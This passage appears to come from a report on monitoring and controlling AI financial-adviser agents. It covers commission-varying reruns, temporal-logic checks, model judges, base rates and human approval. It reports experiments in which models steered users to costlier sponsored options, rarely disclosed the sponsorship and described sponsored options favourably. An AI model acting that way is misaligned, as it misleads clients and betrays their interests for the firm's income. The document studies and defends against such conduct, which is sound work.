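whatever commissions the two runs contain. This is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs taken together, which no single run can show. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term in 2008. Two invented agents show why one run is not enough.

| | Fund B pays more | Fund C pays more |
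|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 recommends | C | C |
| Agent 2 recommends | B | C |

When Fund C pays the higher commission, the two agents leave identical traces. Only the run with the commissions reversed shows that Agent 2 chooses whichever fund pays the higher commission.

The test must vary the commission the product provider pays the firm without changing what the client pays. If a higher commission also raises the client's entry charge, the fund becomes worse for the client, and a loyal agent should change its advice.

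Language models also vary their answers at random. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a study of how models advise households, cites a comparison by Fedyk and colleagues, who found that models respond far more strongly to a client's risk preferences than human advisers do, but also with substantial randomness. Suppose an agent recommends Fund C in 60% of runs regardless of the commission. The probability that only one of two runs recommends Fund C is then $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 48%, even though the firm's income has no effect on the agent's recommendations.

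The tester should therefore compare frequencies over many runs:

$$\Delta = P(\text{recommends C} \mid \text{C pays more}) - P(\text{recommends C} \mid \text{B pays more}).$$

If the true frequencies are 60% and 50%, the tester needs about 390 runs of each version for a conventional significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm can feasibly do this before deploying a new model, but hardly before every recommendation. The test also measures a tendency of the agent, so it can't establish whether the commission affected the advice to a particular client.

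### How models respond to sponsorship

Experiments show that the concern is realistic. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models acted as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour these airlines but did not require it. The user asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a cheaper one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The sponsored airlines were chosen at random in each trial so that a preference for a brand would not distort the result.

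Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Average rates were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the rates may not describe current agents. The wide spread still supports Wu and colleagues' advice to test each model individually.

Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose messages suggested a privileged background (64% on average) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (49%). A firm that tested its agent only with poorer clients would underestimate how often it steers clients toward sponsored options.

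A model can recommend the right product and still break other duties. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest of the five rates above, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time when it recommended a sponsored product. Grok 4.1 described sponsored options in disproportionately positive terms in 96% of cases. A rerun that compares only the names of the recommended products would miss both behaviours, although an ordinary monitor can catch the missing disclosure.

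This experiment was a clean test of loyalty because the two flights differed mainly in price, so the user's goals did not conflict. Funds differ in return, risk and access, and an adviser can nearly always find some way in which the fund with the higher commission is better. Steering is therefore probably harder to recognise in investment advice, even if it is no more common.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with ten open-weight models and the only two of the original 23 that they could still reach. They found three errors in their own implementation that had produced no warning and had each shifted a result by tens of percentage points. A firm that reports a low steering rate should therefore publish its test code and raw answers as well as a description of the method.

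They also found a simple countermeasure. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. A firm could turn this into a rule that a monitor can enforce:

$$\neg\mathit{recommendation}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{comparison}.$$

The agent would have to show the client a table of alternatives before recommending anything. But in the experiment, the user asked for the tables, which listed flights that differed mainly in price. It is unclear whether a table required by the firm would work as well for funds.

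### Influence that a rerun misses

Changing the commission in the agent's input tests only whether that input affects the recommendation. The firm may instead have removed competitors' funds from the menu, or trained the model on conversations in which its own funds did well. The agent then recommends the firm's funds whatever the commission field contains, so it passes the test.

*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes this problem in existing automated advice. Platforms often favour funds issued by their parent company, and income from order routing, securities lending or revenue sharing can bias recommendations in ways that users can't see. A tester can restore the missing funds to the menu and run the agent again. Undoing the effect of biased training is much harder, because it requires another model trained without the bias.

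An agent can also pass by ignoring the client and recommending Fund C to everyone, since its advice then doesn't depend on the commission. A second test should therefore keep the commissions fixed and change the client's time horizon or tolerance for losses. If the change is large enough, the advice should change too. Feng and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Canadian households by Foerster and colleagues, who found that advisers' own characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. Any one of those portfolios might have looked reasonable, and the pattern was visible only across clients.

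A tester can thus answer much of the argument from reasons by rerunning the agent. Reruns can show that a commission influences an agent's advice, which investigators usually can't establish about a person. They can't rule out influences the tester did not vary, and someone still has to decide how large $\Delta$ may be before the firm has put its own interest first.

### Standards whose content comes later

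A more general argument begins with the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in 1945 that most empirical concepts have an "open texture", meaning that no definition can anticipate every case. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. If so, they had not decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's enjoyment, and whoever applies the rule has to decide.

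Therefore, for some runs, the correct answer does not yet exist when the monitor has to give one. Unlike the identical-trace argument, this problem applies even if the monitor has every relevant fact.

The reply is that each decision settles part of the standard for the future. The SEC's staff cite three settled cases from 2021 and 2022 in which investment advisers had put clients' money into money market funds that generated revenue-sharing payments. The advisers had failed to consider cheaper funds that were available to them. A firm can turn these cases into a check:

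$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p\,\forall q.\ \big(\mathit{recommend}(c,p) \wedge \mathit{pays\ firm}(p) \wedge \mathit{cheaper\ equivalent}(q,p)\big) \rightarrow \mathsf{Once}\ \mathit{compared}(c,q).$$

If the agent wants to recommend a fund $p$ that pays the firm, and a money market fund $q$ is available as a cheaper equivalent, the agent must first compare the two. The regulation itself also contains some strict rules, such as the ban on certain sales contests.

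Kaplow's point that rules cost more to write and standards more to apply helps to explain when this conversion is worthwhile. In a simplified form, let $F$ be the cost of writing and testing the rule, $N$ the number of cases, $c_S$ and $c_R$ the costs of applying the standard and the rule to one case, $e$ the additional share of cases that the rule decides wrongly, and $h$ the harm from each such error. The rule is worth writing if

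$$N\,(c_S - c_R - e\,h) > F.$$

Suppose the rule costs 50,000 to write, a human assessment costs 20 per recommendation, and the automatic check costs almost nothing. If the rule makes no additional errors, it pays for itself after 2,500 recommendations. If it wrongly decides an extra 1% of cases, at a cost of 1,000 each, the errors use up half the saving and the break-even point rises to 5,000. At an extra 2%, the errors use up the whole saving and the rule never pays for itself.

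When an agent makes the same kind of recommendation thousands of times a month, there is good reason to write more rules. The high volume does not help with unusual clients, because each kind of unusual case is rare, and a general rule often produces the most errors in these cases.

The conversion is also never complete. The check for money market funds refers to a "cheaper equivalent", so someone has to decide which funds are equivalent. New products raise new questions, and the cited cases are settlements about funds, not decisions about what a language model may recommend. Guidance can also change. A monitor built on the SEC's 2018 proposal would have tested for a "predominant" motive, a term the 2019 final rule dropped.

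*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a rubric for deciding which requirements belong in a runtime check. A requirement is a good candidate if the relevant facts are observable before the action, the rule is precise, applying it takes little ethical or social judgement, and a mistake would be hard to reverse. In the paper's example of a purchasing agent, a spending limit that triggers human approval scores high, while a "fair, explainable, and contestable" ranking of suppliers scores low. The rubric is a design aid that Koch has not tested empirically.

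The rubric gives different results for different parts of D5. Conflict disclosure and the comparison of money market funds are good candidates for automatic enforcement. The choice between Funds B and C is just as urgent, since the client may act on the recommendation within minutes, but it requires the kind of weighing that the rubric excludes. Koch sends such cases to a person by default.

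## Sending judgement-based predicates to a model or a person

A monitor for D4, the duty to recommend only what is suitable, doesn't have to determine suitability itself. Code can check whatever the record settles, a language model or a person can assess the rest, and the monitor can combine the answers as propositions. Let $\mathit{checks}(c,p)$ be true if product $p$ passes the coded tests for client $c$, such as the horizon check and the concentration limit. Let $\mathit{cleared}(c,p)$ be an event that the reviewer's software writes to the record after a favourable assessment. If an assessment stays valid for 24 hours, D4 becomes

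$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p.\ \mathit{recommend}(c,p) \rightarrow \big(\mathit{checks}(c,p) \wedge \mathsf{Once}_{[0,25)}\ \mathit{cleared}(c,p)\big).$$

For the 68-year-old client who needs her savings in 18 months, the coded tests reject the five-year property fund, so nobody has to assess it. The short-term bond fund passes, so a reviewer must decide whether a possible loss of 8,000 is acceptable for her. An enforcer for this formula can ensure that every recommendation has been assessed, but a mistaken assessment also satisfies the formula.

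The Loyal Agents project tests agents in a similar way. Its *Evaluation Methodology* describes 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones, on matters such as purchases and conflicts of interest. Fixed scoring programs check the agent's output before a language model judges it. The project's *Loyal Agent Evals* explains that the tests define loyalty through explicit contract terms because the general law on when software acts as someone's agent is contested. This makes loyalty easier to measure, but an agent could keep every listed term and still be disloyal in a way the contract doesn't mention.

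### Can models sort the predicates?

Before building such a system, someone has to decide which predicates code can settle. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can make this decision. Rhodes calls a predicate decidable if a fixed procedure over stated facts gives the exact answer without interpretation. For example, "Logs are retained for 24 months" is decidable, while "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement.

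Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If a model classifies materiality as decidable, which Rhodes calls over-claiming, the resulting code may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice that materiality was never assessed. If a model sends the three-day limit to a judge, which he calls under-claiming, the firm pays for a model call to compare two dates.

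Rhodes used 832 predicates: 175 from the EU AI Act, 56 from FINRA guidance, 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent, 328 synthetic ones, and 200 clear cases from two public benchmarks. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each classified every predicate. Including runs with varied instructions and wording, the study made about 22,000 model calls.

He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

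$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ the share expected if each model kept its overall rates but classified at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the clear cases, every pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99. On the 231 predicates from regulatory text, the pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.50.

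The labels from GPT-4o and Llama show why the figures are low. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 predicates decidable, and Llama called 145 decidable, including all but two of GPT-4o's. They agreed on 39 decidable predicates and 84 judgement-based ones, or 53% of the total. Chance alone would give 42% agreement, so kappa is 0.20. Given the overlap, the two models seem to rank the predicates in a similar order but set different thresholds for calling one decidable. A firm that relied on Llama would automate three and a half times as many predicates as one that relied on GPT-4o.

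| Model | Regulatory text: over-claimed | Regulatory text: under-claimed | Credit agent's rules: over-claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Over-claiming is the share of judgement-based predicates that a model calls decidable, and under-claiming is the share of decidable predicates that it calls judgement-based. On regulatory text, GPT-4o and Opus erred mostly towards caution, while Sonnet and Llama over-claimed much more. On the credit agent's rules, all four models over-claimed more often, and GPT-4o went from the most cautious model to the least cautious. Rhodes thinks these rules look mechanical because they mention database fields such as "customer consent logged". But the agent writes that field itself, so it isn't attested, and checking it would only confirm the agent's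 own account.

More detailed instructions, with a decision procedure and worked examples, raised kappa on regulatory text to between 0.55 and 0.69. They produced new agreement on 71 predicates, but the agreed answer was correct for only 58% of them. Labelling all 71 decidable would have been correct for 75%. With a different set of equally correct examples, 76% of the new agreements were correct, so accuracy depended heavily on the choice of examples.

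### How far to trust the sorting results

Rhodes is the study's only author and works for the company Confidential Core AI. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text, so the error rates on that text measure disagreement with another model. Kappa between the four models doesn't depend on those labels.

The figures for the credit agent are weaker still. They rest on 24 judgement-based predicates, 20 of which the agent's rule-set marks as needing both a fixed check and a judgement. If those 20 counted as decidable, only four judgement-based predicates would remain. GPT-4o would still over-claim most often, on three of the four, and Opus least often, on one.

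Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all four erred towards caution instead of in opposite directions. Rhodes attributes this difference to sorting whole rules instead of separate predicates, since a whole rule rarely has a purely mechanical test.

The models are also old. Rhodes added a small open-weight model (14 billion parameters) that reasons before it answers, and it over-claimed on 92% of the credit agent's judgement-based predicates. This result is a reason not to assume that longer reasoning solves the problem, but it is weak evidence about current frontier models.

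*BMMS* (2026) found a similar decline on a related question. A panel of models selected obligations that bind an AI system, and a domain expert reviewed 60 of the accepted and rejected items. The expert agreed with 94.4% of the selections from AI vendors' own specifications but only 66.7% of those from conduct regulation. The sample is small, but models again did worse on conduct regulation, the kind of text that an adviser agent's firm would need to sort.

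In the least convincing part of the paper, Rhodes argues that a deployed agent meets unsorted predicates too often for people to sort them. By his own account, decidability is a property of the predicate, not the case, so people need to sort each predicate only once. Sorting 5,000 predicates at five minutes each would take a firm about 420 hours. That is a lot of work, but a large firm can manage it, and afterwards it only has to sort the provisions that change. Rhodes also concludes that the boundary must be settled in advance.

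### COVER

For firms that want to automate the sorting, Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER. It has four steps:

1. Several models classify each predicate, and those they unanimously call decidable go first.
2. A model writes a check for each predicate, consisting of facts to read from the record and a rule that combines them.
3. Software tests the check on sample records. The check must do more than repeat a single fact, read attested fields, give a different result when some fact changes, and give the same result when the record is reworded.
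4. Predicates whose checks fail go to a judge. Others that the models didn't nominate can still be tried if there is time.

The table shows how many predicates each method would assign to code. Precision is the share of these that were decidable, and coverage is the share of all decidable predicates that the method found.

| Predicates | Method | Handed to code | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
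| Regulatory text (231) | all four models agree | 33 | 97% | 21% |
| Credit agent's rules (73) | all four models agree | 41 | 83% | 69% |
| Credit agent's rules (73) | COVER's tests | 20 | 85% | 35% |

On the credit agent's rules, COVER's tests rejected five of the seven judgement-based predicates that the models had unanimously called decidable. But they also rejected many decidable ones, so coverage fell by half while precision rose by only two points. COVER was right about 17 of the 20 predicates it accepted, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. That interval includes 67%, the precision a random selection would average, since 67% of these rules are decidable. On the half of the rules that Rhodes had not used to choose the thresholds, COVER scored 90.0% and plain unanimity 89.5%. He acknowledges that COVER missed its target.

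An earlier version, which he rejected, shows that a check can closely imitate a model judge even if the question needs judgement. It admitted a check if the check always agreed with the judge on new cases. Of the 43 checks it admitted for the EU AI Act, 79% belonged to decidable predicates, but for 16 of the 43 the judge's verdict never varied, so agreement was easy. Among the other 27, 67% belonged to decidable predicates, compared with 62% of all predicates on which the verdict varied.

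A fact that the check uses can also depend on judgement. One check used the fact "agent gave restructuring advice", which a model extracted from the record. The model gave the same answer on every repeated reading, so the fact looked mechanical, even though deciding what counts as advice takes judgement. None of the consistency tests revealed this, but a compliance officer can notice it by reading the check.

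### A verifier for many criteria

After a firm has sorted its predicates, it needs a model or a person to evaluate the judgement-based ones. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the VFM, to do this. The team, which includes the three researchers who built TRAC, suggests using the VFM as TRAC's labeller.

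The VFM reads the conversation once and then answers a list of questions about it, such as whether a reply cites the regulation it applies. It processes each question separately, so adding a question doesn't change the answers to the others. The four-billion-parameter version answered 1,000 questions about a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to check a message before the client receives it.

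Each answer is "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" covers two situations that a monitor has to treat differently. If the product pays no commission, the duty to disclose one doesn't apply and the agent may proceed. If the trace doesn't show whether the product pays one, somebody should find out. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking about the precondition in a separate question.

They tested the VFM on synthetic conversations with questions drawn from five sets of rules. On the three they had trained it on (the EU AI Act, the GDPR and Regulation Best Interest), the VFM was right 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 83.9%. On the two they had not, HIPAA and a payment-card standard, the VFM was right 77.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 75.5%. GPT-5.4 had no such training and ran with little reasoning, so the comparison favours the VFM. Language models wrote the conversations and the reference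 answers, although the researchers checked a sample of 75.

A test on 50 real calls about insurance benefits is more worrying. The trained four-billion-parameter models were right more than 80% of the time, but they judged 19% to 26% of the violations to be compliant, usually with high confidence. A firm that sent only uncertain answers to a person would therefore catch few of these errors. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the VFM is suited to monitoring and escalation but not to enforcement by itself.

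Escalation worked well on another benchmark, where each dialogue came with about 14 rules. The VFM alone reached an $F_1$ score of 0.885, and a larger model that checked all the rules reached 0.922. When the VFM picked the three rules most likely to be broken and the larger model checked only those, the score rose to 0.946. For an adviser's firm, this suggests giving an expensive judge, or a person, a few specific questions instead of the whole conduct manual.

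The VFM's questions must be narrow enough for an auditor to answer from the trace. Pitis and colleagues exclude questions such as whether a reply complies with all relevant SEC regulations. Their results therefore support using a model to check propositions such as "the reply mentions the entry charge", but give little evidence about whether a model can weigh a client's conflicting goals.

### Agreement with experts

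There is little direct evidence on whether model judges agree with compliance experts about advice. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people, five of them finance professionals, compared pairs of personalised recommendations. They preferred the same one as the model judges in 78.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. But people can prefer the better of two recommendations even when both are unsuitable, so this figure doesn't measure agreement about compliance.

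*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested models on a task closer to a compliance decision. Four models small enough to run on a laptop answered checklists on regulatory criteria, including the GDPR and the EU AI Act, for 49 annotated exchanges. They matched the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models would probably do better, but the effect of question order is a good reason for a firm to run its judge several times with the questions in different orders.

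In *EADC* (2026), an automatic judge scored 36 answers on compliance questions only slightly higher on average than a legal expert did. The paper also reports strong correlations. It presents the small average difference as support for automatic judging, but an average can hide errors that cancel out. Other legal studies found weaker agreement. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.452 between a model and four legal experts on one part of appeal judgments. It calls this agreement substantial, but the usual convention classes it as moderate. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models assessed whether selected passages explained human-rights rulings. Kappa with one expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and the paper describes these figures as unreliable because they come from only 30 documents.

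Results from medicine are more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten studies with kappas between 0.59 and 0.88. But agreement can be good overall and still weak on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas were 0.56 to 0.75, while those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A firm should therefore measure agreement for each predicate it hands to a model. This is difficult with *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advisers, because its judge gives a single pass or fail covering guaranteed-return claims, requests for passwords and encouragement to take unsuitable risks. Code could catch many of the password requests, but whether a risk is unsuitable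 depends on the client.

Judges may also share the adviser's weaknesses. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models giving investment advice relied mainly on one client attribute and gave little weight to others, such as age, income and the need for cash. The study didn't test models as judges, but a judge built on a similar model could easily approve advice that ignores the same facts. Telling the judge to act as a compliance lawyer won't necessarily help, because a role doesn't give a model expertise it lacks (Yu, *When AIs Judge AIs*, 2025).

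Dussert proposes using several specialised judges and sending a case to a person when they disagree, but she has not yet tested this. It would catch errors that differ between judges. If all the judges overlook the client's age, they will agree and nobody will review the case. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends comparing judges with examples that people have rated and having experts check the judges periodically. The experts' checks should therefore include some cases on which all the judges agree.

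Vendors have also begun to publish benchmarks for financial advice. Kurz and colleagues mention NeuFin's AI Advice Evidence Benchmark and WealthSchema's FiduciaryBench, which contains US conduct and planning tasks linked to their sources. A link to a rule helps a reader check an answer but doesn't prove that the answer applies the rule correctly. Before relying on a score, a firm should find out who wrote the reference answers, whether independent experts checked them, and what the publisher sells. *FinTrust* (2025), an academic benchmark, tested 11 models and found that all had notable shortcomings in putting the client's interests first and disclosing conflicts. Both FiduciaryBench and *FinTrust* test models as advisers, so a high score on either wouldn't show that a model can judge another adviser's work.

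### When unsuitable advice is rare

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if few recommendations are unsuitable. Let $b$ be the share of unsuitable recommendations. Let sensitivity be the share of these that the judge flags, and specificity the share of suitable ones that it passes. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{unsuitable} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{b \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-b)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

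Suppose 1% of recommendations are unsuitable, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. Here is what happens to 10,000 recommendations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Suitable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. An enforcer that blocked every flagged recommendation would block more than five suitable ones for each unsuitable one. Raising specificity to 99% would increase the share of correct alarms to 48%, while raising sensitivity to 100% would increase it only to 17%.

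Good coded checks make the judge's alarms less reliable, although they improve the system as a whole. Suppose code first catches 60 of the 100 unsuitable recommendations without any false alarms. The judge then sees the other 40 and flags 36 of them, at the same sensitivity as before. Code and judge together find 96, compared with 90 for the judge alone. But the judge still raises 495 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms are now correct. The remaining 40 cases are probably harder than those the code caught, so the judge will probably find fewer than 36.

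Rare violations also distort measures of agreement. In the table above, the judge classifies 94.95% of the recommendations correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly but miss every violation. Its kappa would be zero, which shows the failure that accuracy hides, but the judge's own kappa is only 0.25. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.85 on a test set in which half the recommendations are unsuitable.

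*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, illustrates this problem. A judge based on Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators for one type of violation. For two rare types, kappa was slightly below zero, although the judge and the annotators nearly always agreed. A firm comparing judges should therefore ask for each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of violations in the test set.

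Measuring sensitivity in real use takes a lot of human work. In the example, the 9,415 recommendations without an alarm include 10 unsuitable ones. An expert who reviews a random 500 of them has about a 58% chance of finding none of the 10, which might lead the firm to believe that its judge misses nothing.

### Approval by a person

A person's decision can enter the trace in the same way as a model's. Let $\mathit{approved}(r,c,p,v)$ mean that reviewer $r$ approved product $p$ for client $c$ on the basis of version $v$ of the client's profile, and let $\mathit{current}(c,v)$ mean that $v$ is the latest version. A firm can require

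$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p\,\forall v.\ \big(\mathit{order}(c,p) \wedge \mathit{current}(c,v)\big) \rightarrow \mathsf{Once}\ \exists r.\ \mathit{approved}(r,c,p,v).$$

If the client corrects her time horizon after the approval, the version changes and the order needs a new approval. The simulation by Kurz and colleagues similarly tied each approval to a version of the evidence, and it included cases where someone corrected a fact afterwards.

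The approval has to be an attested field, written by the system the reviewer uses. Koch's purchasing-agent example requires an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter. A monitor can use such a record to establish that somebody using the reviewer's account approved this product for this client before the order. It can also check that the reviewer was authorised to approve the amount.

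None of this establishes that the reviewer read the file, understood the product or would have felt free to refuse. Hospitals have long had a similar problem with computer warnings about prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who overrides most alerts may also dismiss one that matters. Prescribing differs from approving an agent's orders, so these figures can't predict how often a compliance officer would approve an order without reading the file.

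The base-rate example suggests that the same habit could develop. If the judge sends 585 alarms to a reviewer and the reviewer approves every recommendation, 85% of those approvals will be correct. The reviewer would seldom see any consequence of not reading the files, and reading them carefully would take almost 98 hours at ten minutes per alarm.

A firm can measure whether its reviewers notice unsuitable advice by adding test cases whose answers it knows. If a reviewer rejects 28 of 40 unsuitable test cases, the estimated detection rate is 70%. If a judge flags 90% of unsuitable recommendations for review, and the reviewer does equally well on real cases, the judge and reviewer together would stop about 63%. The tests should look like ordinary requests, and an enforcer must ensure that approving one never places an order.

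The monitor can also flag approvals that arrive within a few seconds of the reviewer opening the file. This check finds the most obvious cases of inattentive review, but a reviewer can meet a required reading time by leaving the file open and doing something else. A better record would include the reviewer's reason. For the bond fund, an auditor could verify "client's daughter will cover a shortfall of up to 8,000" more easily than "suitable", which contains no specific fact to check.

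### Assigning duties to layers

People can review only a limited number of cases, so a firm has to decide which controls to build into the system, which to apply during the run, and which to leave to people or later audits. Koch's method for deciding this, published in April 2026, starts with the purpose of a duty. The firm then rewrites the duty as a control with seven entries, scores whether software can enforce it at run time, assigns it to one or more layers, and names the evidence and the person responsible. For D4, the seven entries might be as follows.

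| Entry | Example for D4 |
|---|---|
| Who acts | the adviser agent |
| Action | recommend a product |
| What the action affects | the client's investments |
| Condition | coded checks passed, and an assessment exists for this product and the current profile |
| Decision | allow, or send to a person if the condition fails |
| Evidence | results of the checks and the signed assessment |
| Owner | the firm's head of advice |

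Writing the entries down exposes gaps that a formula can leave. For example, the formula for D4 states when a recommendation is allowed, but not who deals with a client whose case has waited two days for an assessment.

The scoring uses the rubric already applied to D5. Two more of its criteria are that the firm needs to prevent the harm before the action happens and that the outcome leaves clear evidence. D2, on disclosing commissions, meets all six criteria if the disclosure tool keeps a proper record. Koch allows a duty to have several layers because its parts can score differently, and this application of his method to the adviser's duties does the same.

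| Duty | Built into the system | During the run | Decided by a person | Checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: profile first | only the profile service can write profiles | refuse a recommendation without a profile | whether to serve a client who won't answer | recommendations in the chat that the labeller missed |
| D2: disclose commission | the order tool requires a product code | refuse an order without a matching disclosure | disputes about what counts as commission | whether clients received the disclosures |
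| D3: pass on complaints | the session server controls closing | hand over before the session closes | how to answer the complaint | complaints that the labeller missed |
| D4: suitability | approved product list | coded checks, then a current assessment | unclear or flagged cases | a sample of unflagged advice |
| D5: best interest | full list of funds; no sales targets in the agent's instructions | show a comparison before recommending | how to weigh the client's goals | reruns with the commissions changed |
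| D6: client data | no tool that sends files to outside addresses | block other attempts; record leaks | what to tell the client | data routes missing from the log |

Limits built into the system make the other controls easier. If the agent has no tool for emailing outside addresses, an enforcer doesn't need to examine the text of every email for client data. Koch's example is a list of approved vendors, which is far easier to enforce when the purchasing agent has only purchasing tools and narrow credentials.

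Under Koch's method, the firm also does the sorting at design time, so it doesn't need a model to decide during a run whether "suitable" requires judgement. Two employees may still score the same duty differently, so they should score each duty independently and discuss any differences. This will often reveal that one duty contains several predicates. In D3, for example, handing over a recorded complaint is mechanical, but recognising a sarcastic remark as a complaint requires judgement.

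Assignments can change as the firm learns from its reviews. Suppose reviewers have rejected all 60 recommendations that would have left a client over 65 with less than six months of living expenses in cash. The firm could turn this pattern into a coded check so that reviewers no longer have to judge those cases. It should first look for clients the rule would treat wrongly, such as someone whose pension covers all their expenses, and it should let a person approve exceptions.
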